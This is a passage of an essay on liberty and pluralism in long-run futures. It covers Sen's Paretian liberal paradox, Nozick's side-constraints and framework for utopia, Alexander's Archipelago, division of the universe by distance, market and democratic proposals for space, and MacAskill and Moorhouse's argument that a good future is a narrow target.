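- At least two people each have a pair of outcomes whose order they alone decide. Sen calls this minimal liberalism.

In Sen's example, there is one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, which Prude finds disgusting and Lewd finds delightful. Prude would like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let Lewd enjoy it. Lewd would like to read it, but would get even more enjoyment from the thought of Prude having to read it.

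| | First preference | Second preference | Third preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

1. Whether Prude or nobody reads the book is Prude's business. He prefers nobody, so "nobody" ranks above "Prude".
2. Whether Lewd or nobody reads it is Lewd's business. He prefers to read it, so "Lewd" ranks above "nobody".
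3. Both men prefer that Prude reads it rather than Lewd, so "Prude" ranks above "Lewd".
4. The ranking now goes in a circle, and whichever outcome the planner picks, another ranks above it.

*The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (Geist, 2009), a set of lecture slides on Sen's article, covers the two other cases that the general proof needs. If both people decide the same pair, they can disagree about it, so their rights conflict. If their pairs don't overlap, suppose the first person decides between x and y, and the second between z and w. The first ranks the four outcomes w, x, y, z, from best to worst, and the second ranks them y, z, w, x. Their rights put x above y and z above w. Both prefer y to z and w to x, which completes another circle.

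Sen's theorem applies to any planner who wants a consistent ranking of outcomes, whether or not the planner is adding up happiness. It suggests that unanimous preferences can threaten liberty. Someone who thinks freedom makes the world better regardless of what people want must accept that one outcome can be better than another that everybody prefers.

Whether a planner should ignore Prude's wish to keep the book from Lewd depends on Prude's reasons. We could ignore it on the grounds that Lewd's reading is none of Prude's business, but Geist points out that Prude may be worried about how Lewd will behave afterwards, which is a more respectable concern. Sen's framework contains only people's preferences, so it gives the planner no way to examine their reasons.

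Another reply, which Geist traces to the philosopher Allan Gibbard, is that people can waive their rights. If both men exercise theirs, Prude declines the book and Lewd reads it, which is Prude's worst outcome. Both would prefer an agreement that Prude reads the book and Lewd doesn't. Crooked Timber's *Lewd and Prude* (2009) quotes the philosopher G. A. Cohen calling this agreement their "joint first preference". That overstates it, because Prude would still rather nobody read the book.

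A contract that two adults freely make isn't obviously illiberal, but this one would be hard to enforce. Once Prude is alone with the book, he would rather leave it shut, and Lewd would rather pick it up, so somebody would have to supervise what they read in private. The men may also decline to make the contract, because a person can want something and still think it wrong to bargain for it. A planner who imposed the same outcome because both would prefer it would be acting like the surgeon who operates on a conscious patient without asking.

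Other critics think Sen misdescribed rights. A right to choose what to read gives a person control over her own actions, not over how society ranks two complete outcomes. The economist Wulf Gaertner and colleagues showed in 1992 that these two kinds of control can differ. In their example, two people each choose a white or a blue shirt without knowing what the other will wear. The first likes to match, preferably in white, but would most hate to be in white while the other is in blue. The second likes to differ, and would most hate for both to be in blue. If each chooses so as to rule out their worst outcome, the first wears blue and the second wears white. Since the second is in white, the first would have preferred white too. On Sen's definition her right seems to have been violated, yet she chose her own shirt and nobody interfered.

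This is a better account of what most people mean by a right. It removes the contradiction, because Prude can refuse the book and Lewd can read it without anyone having to rank the results. But it doesn't remove the conflict between liberty and unanimous preference, since there is another outcome they would both prefer. A follower of Mill could say that unanimity should settle which rights people have, not which outcome follows when they use them. Prude and Lewd might both prefer to live where people choose their own reading, even if they regret some of the results.

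List (2004), in *The impossibility of a Paretian republican*, argues that Pettit's idea of freedom as the absence of domination is formally very close to Sen's idea, and so runs into a version of the same paradox. Sen suggested that liberty may depend less on finding the right rule for society than on people learning to respect one another's personal choices. For example, the circle would disappear if Prude stopped caring what Lewd read.

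### Rights as limits on action

Nozick's solution in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) is to keep rights out of the ranking. Rights limit what people may do, and society can rank only the outcomes left after everyone has exercised their rights. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy*, he concluded that the only legitimate state is a minimal one that protects life, liberty, property and contract.

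Lecture notes from Pomona College illustrate the difference between a limit and a goal with a sheriff who can execute an innocent man to stop rioters from killing ten innocent people. If his goal is to minimise violations of the right to life, he should execute the man, unless doing so would have other bad effects. If the right is a limit on action, or "side-constraint" in Nozick's phrase, he must not, even though more people will die. Darwall made the same point about autonomy, using the case of interfering with one person to stop others from interfering with two.

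Nozick defends such limits by appealing to the separateness of persons. A woman who visits the dentist suffers now so that she will suffer less later. But when the sheriff kills one man for the sake of ten, that man loses everything while others benefit, and there is no larger person who is better off on balance. An introduction to Nozick from Essential Scholars (2022) describes rights in his theory as these same limits, so Smith's right not to be used is the limit on what Jones may do to Smith.

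A strict side-constraint forbids a small violation even when it would prevent many larger ones. Suppose you could stop ten kidnappings by taking a stranger's car without permission. The constraint forbids it, though each kidnapping is a far worse violation than the theft. Appealing to the separateness of persons does little to justify this, because the ten victims are separate people too. The chapter *Side constraints, Lockean individual rights, and the moral basis of libertarianism* (2011) finds that Nozick's argument slides from "to some extent" to "entirely". We might accept limits on using one person for the benefit of others without accepting that we may never do so.

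A more promising defence starts with what a person may refuse. Most people think a woman may keep her own career and friendships even if she could do more good by giving them up. That permission would be worth little if other people could force her to give them up. This argument supports strong protection against large sacrifices, such as the one the sheriff considers, but much weaker protection for the owner of the car, who would have been wrong to refuse if you had been able to ask.

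Uncertainty creates another problem for absolute rights. Almost everything we do carries some risk of violating somebody's rights, so a ban on all such risks would forbid driving to work. A ban on only those acts with at least a 1% chance of a violation would permit a person to perform 1,000 independent acts with a 0.9% chance each, and that person would almost certainly violate somebody's rights. Cote argues that the absolute view can't be extended to uncertain cases without undermining the reasons for holding it, and defends a moderate view that weighs liberty against welfare.

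Nozick left open whether it could be right to violate a constraint to avert a catastrophe. Even if it could, rights would still work differently from ordinary goods with a very high weight. A planner who gave great weight to the right to life would kill one innocent person to stop two murders, since two violations are worse than one. Someone who accepts a constraint with an exception for catastrophes would refuse, and might kill the person only if thousands of lives were at stake.

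### How free people upset a pattern

Nozick also argued that liberty upsets any fixed pattern of distribution. He asks readers to start from whichever distribution of money they think is just, such as equal shares. A million people then each pay 25 cents extra to watch the basketball player Wilt Chamberlain. Chamberlain receives $250,000 and the shares are no longer equal, although everyone who paid did so willingly. To preserve the pattern, the government would have to stop people from spending their money as they like, or keep taking back what they had given him.

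A perfectly optimised future is also a pattern. Suppose our planner gives everyone the ideal mixture of joy and freedom. Some people will use their freedom to join a strict religious order, and others will give up pleasures for dangerous expeditions. The planner can override them or accept that the mixture will change. If she had calculated the ideal number of farmers and pharmacists, Anna's wish to take over the farm could upset that too.

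Nozick's argument is strong against exact patterns but much weaker against loose ones. A government that wants nobody to fall below a minimum income can announce a tax in advance and let people spend the rest as they like, without watching every ticket sale. Nozick would object to the tax too, but only because he thinks people who hold a just share have full rights over it, including the right to pass it on untaxed. Someone who favours equal shares may never have meant to grant that right. The fans' children also didn't agree to the new distribution, and they may grow up with fewer options because of it.

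A planner could likewise settle for a range of good futures and let people choose among them. That would leave them much more choice than aiming for the single best one, though she might have to accept a lower total value.

### Does technology favour goals over limits?

Liberal and utilitarian aims have often coincided. The abolition of slavery protected people from their masters and prevented an enormous amount of misery. A utilitarian who accepts Mill's argument from knowledge also has a reason to support people's rights.

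Some technologists fear that AI will help people to maximise things more than it helps them to protect their boundaries. Whoever controls a system powerful enough to raise everyone's welfare could also use it to reshape other people's lives without their consent. Small disagreements could then matter a great deal. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith imagines utilitarians who come to favour slightly different kinds of perfect pleasure. Each group might regard a universe full of another group's favourite as almost entirely wasted. Carlsmith thinks liberalism requires people to respect certain boundaries and cooperate on terms that benefit everyone, which is a more modest demand than sharing the same values.

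Liberal technologists therefore want inventors to prioritise tools that protect people. Their favourite example is encryption, because scrambling a message takes almost no time, while a supercomputer might need hundreds of years to unscramble it without the key. Vaccines and home solar panels also make people harder to threaten. They cite the history of weapons to show that technology can spread or concentrate power. Bronze was scarce, so a small armed elite could dominate everyone else. Iron was plentiful, and rulers who needed large armies had to consider the interests of more of their subjects. Armoured knights concentrated power again, until mass-produced firearms made large armies important once more.

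The fear is reasonable, but the power to reshape the world doesn't especially favour utilitarians. A tyrant who wants obedience or a zealot who wants converts gains as much from it as someone who wants to maximise happiness. It would be more accurate to say that it favours people with ambitious goals over people who want to be left alone. Not every invention has this effect. The printing press made useful knowledge easier to obtain, and also made it easier to publish what a ruler disliked.

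Protective tools have limits as well. Encryption doesn't help a dissident whose captors can beat the password out of her. If digital minds can suffer, encryption could also hide their torture. Preventing that would require an authority with the power to inspect encrypted systems, and people would then need protection from that authority.

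## How could many value systems share one future?

People with different values could each live as they thought best in separate communities that left one another alone. But these communities would still share a planet or a galaxy, and some would be far more powerful than others. Any plan for such a future therefore has to specify who makes decisions, what the communities have in common, and how they settle disputes. The best-known plan is Nozick's, which begins with a thought experiment.

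### Nozick's imagined worlds

In the last part of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick asks what the best possible world would be like. He thinks the answer depends on the person, because you and your neighbour would pick different worlds. So he looks for a world that is best for each person in it, by that person's own standards.

Suppose you could create any world, with any inhabitants, just by imagining it. Everyone in your world has the same power. They can stay or leave for worlds they imagine, and the people in those worlds can leave too. Nozick calls a world an "association" if all its inhabitants are free to go, and an "east-berlin" if some are not. An association is stable if none of its members can imagine another they would rather join and think would last.

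If you imagine a kingdom where a thousand subjects work for you, they will imagine the same kingdom without you and move there. An association is unstable if some group of its members would all be better off on their own. Competition between associations also affects what each person receives. Suppose a doctor would be worth 100 units to either of two associations, so neither will offer more than 100 to have her. If the first offers 60, the second gains by offering 70, and the bidding stops only near 100. Nozick concludes that people in a stable association receive roughly what they contribute, unless all its members accept another rule, such as equal shares.

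Nozick's rule is that you may not give people desires that you know will tie them to you or to your world, so you can't keep your kingdom by imagining subjects who want nothing more than to obey you. He adds the rule to make the thought experiment work, but it points to a real difficulty, since anyone who can shape what people want can make them stay even when they are free to leave.

Nozick doesn't prove that any association would be stable. If a community of n people always produced n² units and shared them equally, each person would get n, so everyone would do better in a larger community and no size would be stable. He is more hopeful than this example suggests because people also benefit from one another's company without making anyone worse off. He expects them to prefer living among people whose talents are different from their own but just as great, rather than being the only talented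 person in a mediocre group.

Bader, in *The framework for utopia*, points out that diversity has no value of its own in Nozick's argument. We need many communities only because people want different things. If everyone wanted the same kind of community, one would be enough, and Nozick would not object to the monoculture.

### From imagined worlds to a minimal state

In reality, people have to form communities with whoever is available. Communities can attack one another, and may hide the alternatives from their members. Moving is also expensive. Bader shows that unless people can leave freely and cheaply, their staying is not good evidence that a community suits them. For example, a woman may stay in a village she dislikes because leaving would use up her savings, or because guards would stop her at the border.

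Nozick thinks we can still get fairly close to the imagined worlds by letting people found, join and leave communities. He names dozens of people, including Socrates, Elizabeth Taylor, the Buddha and Henry Ford, and challenges the reader to describe one society that would be best for all of them. Would it be rich or austere? Would it have marriage, private property or religion? He doesn't believe one set of answers could suit everyone. Even people who share the same values may weigh them differently, so they too would do better with a choice of communities.

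In Nozick's framework, each community makes its own rules, which need not be libertarian. A commune can insist on equal sharing and refuse to let a member keep her wages while she lives there. A central authority stops communities from invading one another, settles disputes they can't settle peacefully, and protects each person's right to leave and live elsewhere. Someone who fears that her community will change after she settles there can ask for a contract that promises her compensation. Nozick would make the framework permanently voluntary, though he thinks a free system would let a man sell himself into slavery. Mill wanted courts to treat such a contract as void.

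Nozick identifies this framework with the minimal state he defends earlier in the book. He therefore has to explain why a commune may force its members to share while a nation may not. He answers that members of a small community can't avoid meeting people who break its rules, and that they may own its land jointly. But he admits he doesn't know what to say about a village where most people want to ban offensive behaviour on public streets. This is a large gap, because most real communities resemble that village more than a commune.

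Bader thinks the best case for a minimal state is its neutrality. If a state requires every community to run a school, people who want a community without one can't have it. A minimal state doesn't rule out any kind of community, and if everyone already lived in their ideal community, a larger state would have nothing extra to do. But Bader doubts that the framework has to be the minimal state, since many larger states also leave room for experiments. The neutrality argument is also much weaker before people have found communities that suit them, when a poor family might need help paying to move.

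Some people want their way of life to exist, others hope to persuade everyone to adopt it, and still others would impose it by force. Nozick calls the last group imperialists, and his framework doesn't let them do this. Critics complain that he excludes them on moral grounds while claiming to rely on none. Bader replies that imperialists may live together by whatever rules they like, and that the framework only stops them from conquering others. Everyone's wishes about their own community can be fulfilled at once, but their wishes about other communities can't, because two groups may each want to convert the other.

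This is a good defence of Nozick's consistency, but it gives imperialists little reason to accept the framework. A man who thinks his neighbours are damning themselves may care far more about saving them than about how his own town is run. As Bader acknowledges, any framework imposes its ideals on people who would prefer a different one.

### The Archipelago

The blogger Scott Alexander reached a similar design from a different problem. In *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014), he recalls trying to diet while colleagues kept leaving open boxes of doughnuts in the doctors' lounge, where he always took at least one. Nobody forced him, but his colleagues made it harder to live as he wanted. If the law ignores such indirect harms, people will struggle to live among others who share their habits, but if it counts them, everyone has an excuse to ban a neighbour's way of life.

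Alexander's solution is to let people separate. A wizard reveals an uninhabited archipelago and gives a ship to any group large enough to start a colony. Conservatives can found a colony that bans indecent films, while libertarians can found one with no business regulations, and dieters can ban the doughnuts. Each colony writes a charter that sets out its ideals and its form of government, which may be anything from direct democracy to absolute monarchy. A central government called UniGov has a few duties:

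- It bans war between communities and enforces the ban with a shared army.
- It stops communities from harming one another in other ways, for example through carbon emissions.
- It keeps out unwanted media and goods, so that nobody can bring televisions to a community that wants to live without modern technology.
- It gives free passage to anyone who wants to leave, and teaches every child about the other communities.
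- It collects extra tax from people who use one community's expensive schools and then move somewhere with lower taxes.

Alexander notes that the Archipelago resembles Nozick's proposal. UniGov does considerably more than a minimal state, though Alexander says it does very little. It sends teachers into communities that may not want them and controls what outsiders can broadcast. The Archipelago therefore supports Bader's doubt that a framework for many communities has to be minimal.

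UniGov also has to define harm. Global warming is an easy case. But suppose young people keep leaving a strict religious island because they have heard how much fun their neighbours have. The elders will say that the neighbours are corrupting their children, and UniGov will have to rule on the kind of indirect harm that Alexander hoped to stop arguing about. Such disputes should be less common than they are now, because each community controls most of its contact with the others. Some would remain, because UniGov insists on telling children about the other communities they could join.

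Alexander treats the Archipelago as a pure case to compare with existing societies. He doesn't present it as a practical plan, partly because we have no empty frontier, but he thinks we can move towards it by leaving unusual groups alone and by forming subcultures. People who spend most of their time online already choose much of their company and many of the rules they live by. But an online group can't offer its members different property laws or a quiet street, because those require territory.

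### Dividing the universe by distance

Space could provide the missing frontier, but some people, such as total utilitarians, would want to use every galaxy. *Stratified Utopia*, an essay about the long-run future, proposes a division that would give them nearly everything while leaving Earth alone.

The essay contrasts two kinds of values, and one person can hold both. "Mundane" values include raising children, enjoying weekends and protecting sacred places. They mostly concern Earth and the fairly near future, and a billion more galaxies would do little to satisfy them. "Exotic" values, such as maximising total well-being, depend on quantity. Someone who holds them would be about as happy with a remote galaxy as a nearby one, even if it takes billions of years to reach. Mundane values would therefore govern Earth and its surroundings, and exotic values would govern the rest. Between the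 two, the essay describes increasingly strange layers, from ordinary human life with better institutions, through long-lived people and virtual worlds, to matter arranged for pure pleasure.

A numerical example in the essay shows why both sides might agree. Let x be the share of nearby resources devoted to exotic values, and y the share of distant resources devoted to them. Then

mundane satisfaction = 100(1 − x) + (1 − y)

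exotic satisfaction = x + 100y

| Division | Mundane satisfaction | Exotic satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| Each side gets half of everything | 50.5 | 50.5 |
| Mundane side gets nearby resources, exotic side gets distant ones | 100 | 100 |
| Mundane side gets distant resources, exotic side gets nearby ones | 1 | 1 |
| Exotic side gets everything | 0 | 101 |

Dividing by distance gives each side 100 of a possible 101 units, or about 99% of what it could want. Both do much better than if they split everything in half. But the last row shows that the exotic side would gain one more unit by taking everything. If it were strong enough to do so, the agreement would depend on its goodwill, or on its losing more than that unit in a fight.

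The essay's author gives this kind of future a probability of about 5%, by multiplying rough estimates for four assumptions:

- Resources go to the side that values them most (75%).
- The two sides have comparable influence when the division takes place (50%).
- They still want different resources at that time (45%).
- The division lasts (30%).

The author thinks the first assumption could hold under trade, bargaining, a single ruler with both kinds of values, or even war, since each side would fight hardest for what it most wanted. A commenter expects a war to end with one side taking everything. That seems more likely, because whoever won the distant galaxies would soon have overwhelming resources to attack Earth with. The division might still survive if planets were much easier to defend than to capture.

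The third assumption could fail if mundane values changed. Some attachments will stay local, because a site in another galaxy can't replace Mecca or the Ganges for pilgrims. But people also compete for status, and a man who tells an AI to make him as rich as possible may lead it to claim distant stars he has no use for. If both sides came to value distant resources in the same way, one side's gain would be the other's loss, and the table would no longer apply.

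Distance also can't satisfy people who object to what others are doing, wherever they do it. In another objection, a commenter on the essay imagines one person who sees wild nature as full of suffering and another who sees living in an environment managed by AI as torture. The author replies that people who care most about suffering usually care about its total amount, so they would care more about distant space than about Earth. This helps when both sides would accept a trade, but someone who thinks animals on Earth are in agony may still object to their suffering even if she is given a galaxy.

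Two groups may also want the same place. The author admits that the plan has no answer for the Temple Mount in Jerusalem, where some people want to rebuild the Jewish Temple and others want to preserve the Al-Aqsa Mosque. According to *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures*, the standard proposal for such conflicts is a lottery, but nobody has specified how to run or enforce one. Believers who lose may not accept that a lottery can settle the dispute.

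For anyone who values choice, the essay's "firewalls" are a more serious problem. These barriers would stop people in the inner layers from learning about the outer ones, so that ordinary life would not come to seem trivial. When the inner residents died, they could move to a better layer if they would have agreed to it on reflection. Until then, they couldn't choose an alternative they had never heard of, and somebody else would have to work out what they would have wanted, much as the planner does in world B. The outermost layers might contain nobody able to choose anything. So this future could satisfy many values while giving individuals little say over how they live.

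### Markets and democracy in space

Goldstein and Salib, in *Liberalism Forever* (August 2026), argue for carrying markets and democracy into the far future instead of aiming for a particular way to divide it up. They compare today's pessimists with Karl Marx, who noticed real problems in industrial society but didn't foresee that institutions would respond with higher wages and welfare states. They picture humans and AIs living on countless planets, with each planet largely governing itself. Planets would join federations, which would join wider ones. The wider the federation, the fewer rules it would have, and the widest might do little more than keep the peace. People would settle disputes through trade, courts and elections.

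Goldstein and Salib's case for markets relies partly on the economist Friedrich Hayek. He makes a point similar to the Cosmos Institute's about scattered knowledge, and adds that prices draw this knowledge out. A woman may not know whether she would accept a smaller house for a shorter journey to work until she sees the prices. Goldstein and Salib accept that AI could analyse information far better than Soviet planners did. But it would first have to obtain the information, and some of it may not exist until people make real choices.

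This is a strong argument against a planner who has only records, though it again supports choice only as an instrumental good. Prices also give more weight to the wishes of the rich. Goldstein and Salib would use taxes and transfers to correct this, so the fairness of their markets depends on how well democracy works.

Goldstein and Salib also defend markets against the fear that the first people to reach distant planets will own them forever. They think settlers could claim medium-sized holdings and later sell them to others with better uses for them, while governments could break up monopolies, as the United States did with Standard Oil. But an owner who wants as many planets as possible may never sell one. Goldstein and Salib reply that even two such owners can benefit from trade. If one specialises in propulsion and the other in computing, both can reach and use more of the universe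 before its expansion carries distant galaxies out of range. Even so, a small community looking for a planet might find that neither owner would sell.

Goldstein and Salib think democracy's great advantage is that it corrects mistakes. Voters can notice that things are going badly and vote the government out without knowing which policy is best. The losing side accepts the result because it may win next time. Goldstein and Salib expect this ability to correct mistakes to matter more in future, when people will face a wider range of unfamiliar decisions and a long-lived dictator could preserve a bad one for centuries.

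But voters can't reverse every mistake. A new government can repeal a tax, but it can't restore a forest planet that its predecessor turned into computers. Distance is also a problem. Light takes about 100,000 years to cross the Milky Way, so a galaxy-wide election would last far longer than recorded history. The federations in *Liberalism Forever* suit these distances because the widest ones make few decisions, but this also means that mistakes in the rules everyone shares would be the hardest to correct.

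Goldstein and Salib's remaining argument concerns what the philosopher John Rawls called reasonable pluralism, the fact that sensible people disagree about how to live. Elections and legislatures help these people compromise, and rights protect those who lose the vote. The need for compromise will grow if future societies include emulated humans and several kinds of AI. These institutions should also reduce the risk of lock-in, a state in which nobody can change the prevailing values or institutions. Goldstein and Salib point out that a much-discussed argument that lock-in is possible assumes a single institution with unchallenged military and economic power, which has never existed. That history offers only limited reassurance, because the argument is about technology that would make such an institution possible.

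AI could also undermine elections. If every AI had a vote, someone could create millions of AIs that shared her opinions, and whoever bought the most computing power would win. To prevent this, Goldstein and Salib suggest limiting the share of votes that AIs can cast, restricting how fast AIs can reproduce, or denying a vote to AIs that only carry out their owners' wishes. Even in a system that relies on correcting mistakes, many of these rules would have to be ones that an ordinary majority couldn't change.

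### The valley and the Builders

Suppose a community of farmers wants to live in a valley on Earth without any machine invented after 1800. Their neighbours, the Builders, want to turn all available matter into computers that run as many happy minds as possible. The Builders are far more powerful. They don't dislike the farmers, but they could use the valley's matter and sunlight.

| Design | Who decides | What everyone shares | How people settle disputes | What happens to the two communities |
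|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nozick's framework | Each community | A minimal state | The state enforces rights | Farmers keep their land, and Builders may claim most unowned matter |
| The Archipelago | Each community, under its charter | UniGov, with its army and taxes | UniGov rules on harm and contact | Farmers can keep machines out, and Builders must leave room for new colonies |
| Division by distance | Whoever makes the original division | A boundary between regions | They keep to the boundary | Farmers stay on Earth, and Builders use distant galaxies |
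| Markets and layered democracy | Owners and voters | Markets, courts and a basic constitution | They trade, sue and vote | Farmers can refuse to sell, and Builders settle or buy what they can |

The Builders could ruin the valley without entering it, by surrounding the sun with solar panels. Nozick holds that people may take unowned things only if this leaves nobody else worse off, so the Builders would have to let enough light through or compensate the farmers. UniGov could treat blocking sunlight as a kind of pollution, and a democratic federation could pass a law against it. A division by distance would avoid the problem because the Builders would work around other stars.

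The Builders could also offer each farmer a fortune for her plot. If a few accepted, machines would soon surround the rest, even if every farmer would have preferred to keep the valley as it was. Nozick recognises that agreements among separate landowners tend to collapse because each owner is tempted to break them. The farmers would be safer if they owned the valley jointly. But a government could still tax land according to what the Builders would pay for it, and people who farmed with horses could never afford that tax. Markets would therefore protect the valley only if voters or a constitution exempted it from such taxes, and the farmers would have few votes.

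The use of unclaimed matter affects people who belong to neither community. A farmer's daughter may want a life with modern medicine but no interest in the Builders' project. If the Builders have already claimed everything outside the valley, she can't found a new community. UniGov promises land to any group with enough support, so it has to stop the Builders long before they use everything. According to *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures*, liberal plans for a plural future assume, among other things, that there is enough space and that somebody can restrain those who would fill it with one thing.

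The Builders needn't give up much for the reserve. *Stratified Utopia* cites an estimate by the economist Robin Hanson and colleagues that, if other civilisations are also expanding, humanity might control between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. Even at the lower figure, setting aside one galaxy in a thousand would leave 100 galaxies for everyone else, enough for an enormous number of communities, and the Builders would lose only 0.1% of what they wanted. It would be much harder to get them to accept equal shares for every community, since each galaxy they gave up would be as great a loss to them as the last.

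This assumes that the Builders want the valley only for its matter and light. Suppose they learn how the farmers slaughter their pigs and conclude that the pigs suffer needlessly. They would then have a reason to shut the valley down even if they owned every other star. The farmers' way of life would depend on whether some authority was strong enough to stop the Builders and thought the farmers should be free to decide how to treat their pigs.

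## Is a plural future the goal, or a way to find the best one?

Suppose the Builders are right, and after centuries of argument everyone, including the farmers, knows that the valley would be better as computers running happy minds. Some farmers still want to farm. Should the Builders leave them alone?

If we discovered how best to live, someone who values a plural future only as a way to find that out would say we no longer need it. The nineteenth-century philosopher Auguste Comte asked why, if we don't allow free thinking in chemistry, we should allow it in morals or politics. Berlin quotes this question in *Two Concepts of Liberty* and grants that it would be hard to answer if experts could discover the correct ends of life. People defend a plural future on at least four grounds, and we can ask whether each would still hold after such a discovery.

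### Mill's experiments in living

In *On Liberty*, Mill argues that variety is useful because people can learn from one another's experiments in living. Only a few of these experiments improve on existing practice, but without them, he says, human life would become a stagnant pool. He puts a time limit on this argument, saying that diversity is good "until mankind are much more capable than at present" of seeing every side of the truth. Once everyone knows the result of an experiment, people learn nothing from repeating it.

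Mill also points out that a good custom may not suit a person with an unusual character. That would remain true however much people knew. But a planner with full knowledge would know which life suits each person and could assign it to them.

Mill's other argument, that people develop judgment only by using it, has no time limit. He thinks the same is true of perception and even moral preference, which "are exercised only in making a choice". He asks what a person would be worth as a human being if others guided him along a good path and he never used these faculties. He also thinks it would be a considerable loss to replace even the people of his own day with automatons in human form that built houses, fought battles and said prayers.

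This argument gives people a permanent reason to choose for themselves, but it doesn't require them to choose differently from one another. A mathematics student gains from working out a proof that is already in the back of the book, and students who all work well will arrive at the same theorem. In the same way, everyone could use their own judgment and settle on the same kind of life.

### Berlin's conflicting goods

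Berlin denies that there is a single correct answer to how people should live. In a 1988 address published in The New York Review of Books, he recalls the shock of reading Machiavelli, who thought that a republic like ancient Rome needed proud and forceful citizens, and that people who practised Christian humility would be trampled. Machiavelli preferred the Roman virtues but never said the Christian ones were false. Berlin concluded that supreme values can be incompatible. Strict justice may rule out mercy, and an artist may be able to produce a masterpiece only by making his family miserable. Berlin thinks the idea of a world that contains every good in full is incoherent, not just unattainable.

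Berlin distinguishes this view from relativism, which treats a difference in values like a difference in taste. If you like champagne and I like coffee, there is nothing more to discuss. He thinks that values are objective and limited in number, and that people can understand why another culture lives by values they themselves reject.

If Berlin is right, no single life or society is best, so this reason for valuing freedom would still hold even if we knew everything about ethics. Berlin says it gives freedom its value "as an end in itself and not as a temporary need". He adds that freedom to choose would lose its central importance if people could reach a state in which their ends never conflicted.

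But the conflict between goods doesn't by itself show that people should choose for themselves. If nobody can rank a life in medicine against a life in music, a planner can't improve on people's own choices, but a planner who assigned half the population to each wouldn't be making a mistake about values.

A large enough future would also ease some of these conflicts. One planet could live by the Roman virtues and another by the Christian ones, so the universe could contain both even though no single society could. This is a reason for variety, no matter who arranges it. Other conflicts would arise on every planet. Berlin remarks that total liberty for wolves is death to the lambs, and wherever the strong live among the weak, someone has to decide how much liberty the strong may have.

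### Domination and moral uncertainty

Pettit's objection to the kind master would also apply if the master knew what was best. Even a wise master might offend us. Kant called paternalism the greatest despotism imaginable, and Berlin thinks this is because it insults people by denying that they are entitled to run their lives by their own purposes, rational or not. Berlin also cites the French liberal Benjamin Constant, who feared the amount of power more than the character of whoever held it, and thought some weapons "too heavy for the human hand". Moral knowledge would not remove that danger, because a ruler can know what is best and still do something else.

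Like Mill's argument about judgment, however, this objection gives a reason to protect choice but not diversity. If everyone chose the same life and had no master, a republican would not object. The objection may not even protect individuals very well. Berlin observes that people often prefer harsh treatment by members of their own nation or class to gentle rule by outsiders, because their own people recognise them as equals. A community can throw off a foreign master to gain that recognition and still leave its members with little freedom.

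The remaining reason for a plural future is uncertainty about morality. A planner who isn't sure that hedonism is true shouldn't turn every galaxy into machines for producing pleasure. This reason can persuade even people who think one future is best, but by definition it disappears once everyone knows which one. In practice it might never disappear, because knowing the truth feels the same as being certain and wrong, and the farmers could fairly ask how the Builders can tell the difference.

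### A narrow target

The strongest case against leaving the future to free choice is that free and happy people might miss nearly everything that matters. MacAskill and his colleague Fin Moorhouse make the main part of this case in Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025). They describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion people, all wonderfully happy, who can do almost anything they like as long as they don't harm others. People choose among many cultures, nature has recovered, and animals and digital minds hardly suffer. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this future could still fall far short of the best possible one, though many liberals would think it about as good as a future could be.

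They compare the common-sense utopia with a "best feasible future", one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. They value that future at 1 and extinction at 0, and call a future "mostly great" if its value is above 0.5. These numbers reflect preferences between gambles. If you would rather toss a coin between the best feasible future and extinction than be sure of the common-sense utopia, you value the utopia at less than 0.5.

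A single mistake could remove most of a future's value. People might treat digital minds as property, or settle one solar system when they could have filled billions of galaxies with flourishing lives. They might build a monoculture when diversity matters. A majority might ban the most valuable experiences as unnatural, much as most countries now ban recreational drugs. The inhabitants might never notice the mistake, as many people in past societies saw nothing wrong with slavery.

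MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate this with a simple model. Each future gets a random score between 0 and 1 on each of five independent features, and its value is the product of those scores. One low score makes the whole product low, as chronic pain can spoil a life that is otherwise going well. The average value is (1/2)⁵, or about 0.03, while a future at the 99.9th percentile scores about 0.48. Fewer than 2% of futures reach half of that.

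The result depends heavily on multiplying the five scores. If we average them instead, about 69% of futures reach at least half the value of a future at the 99.9th percentile. The scores also may not be independent, since a society that thinks carefully about digital minds will probably think carefully about animals. Because no score can fall below zero, the model leaves out futures that are worse than extinction.

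If freedom is one of the five features, the model also gives a reason not to let planners abolish it, because the total would then be zero. A narrow target is a reason to doubt that people will hit it by accident, but it doesn't show that a planner would do better.

### What would make a view easier to satisfy?

MacAskill and Moorhouse call a moral view "fussy" if few of the likely futures are mostly great by its standard, and "easygoing" if many are. Views on which value grows in proportion to resources are fussy for two reasons. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so perfecting only the Milky Way would achieve just one part in 20 billion of the possible value. The best use of a galaxy may also be far better than almost any other, in which case even settling every galaxy would not be enough to make the future mostly great.

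Putting a maximum on value looks like an easy remedy, but MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that it works only in one form.

| What has a maximum | How goods and bads combine | What a mostly great future needs |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Either way | Nearly all resources in almost exactly the best use |
| The value of the whole universe | Either way | The same |
| The value humanity adds | The limit applies to each separately | Almost no bads at all |
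| The value humanity adds | Subtract bads from goods, then apply the limit | A moderate surplus of goods |

An upper limit on the value of the whole universe makes no practical difference if the universe contains vast numbers of alien civilisations. Humanity could then change the total only slightly, and a smooth curve is almost straight over such a small range.

To see why the third view is fussy, suppose that a utopia around one star gets humanity halfway to the maximum value for goods, and that the view treats bads in the same way. A civilisation around all 10²² reachable stars would be very close to the maximum for goods. But if one part in 10²² of it went wrong, it would contain one star's worth of bads, enough to cancel half the maximum value of goods.

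Only the fourth view is easygoing, and it has an odd consequence. A future with a million galaxies of misery and just enough happy galaxies to balance them would be no better than extinction. On this view, adding one common-sense utopia around a single star would make that future mostly great.

MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that most plausible views are fussy. Someone who is unsure which view is right could average them. If she gives equal weight to one fussy view, which values the common-sense utopia at almost nothing, and two easygoing views, which each value it at 0.8, the average is about 0.53, so the utopia just counts as mostly great. This assumes that the gap between extinction and the best feasible future matters equally on all three views. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that more plausible ways of comparing the views give the fussy one more influence.

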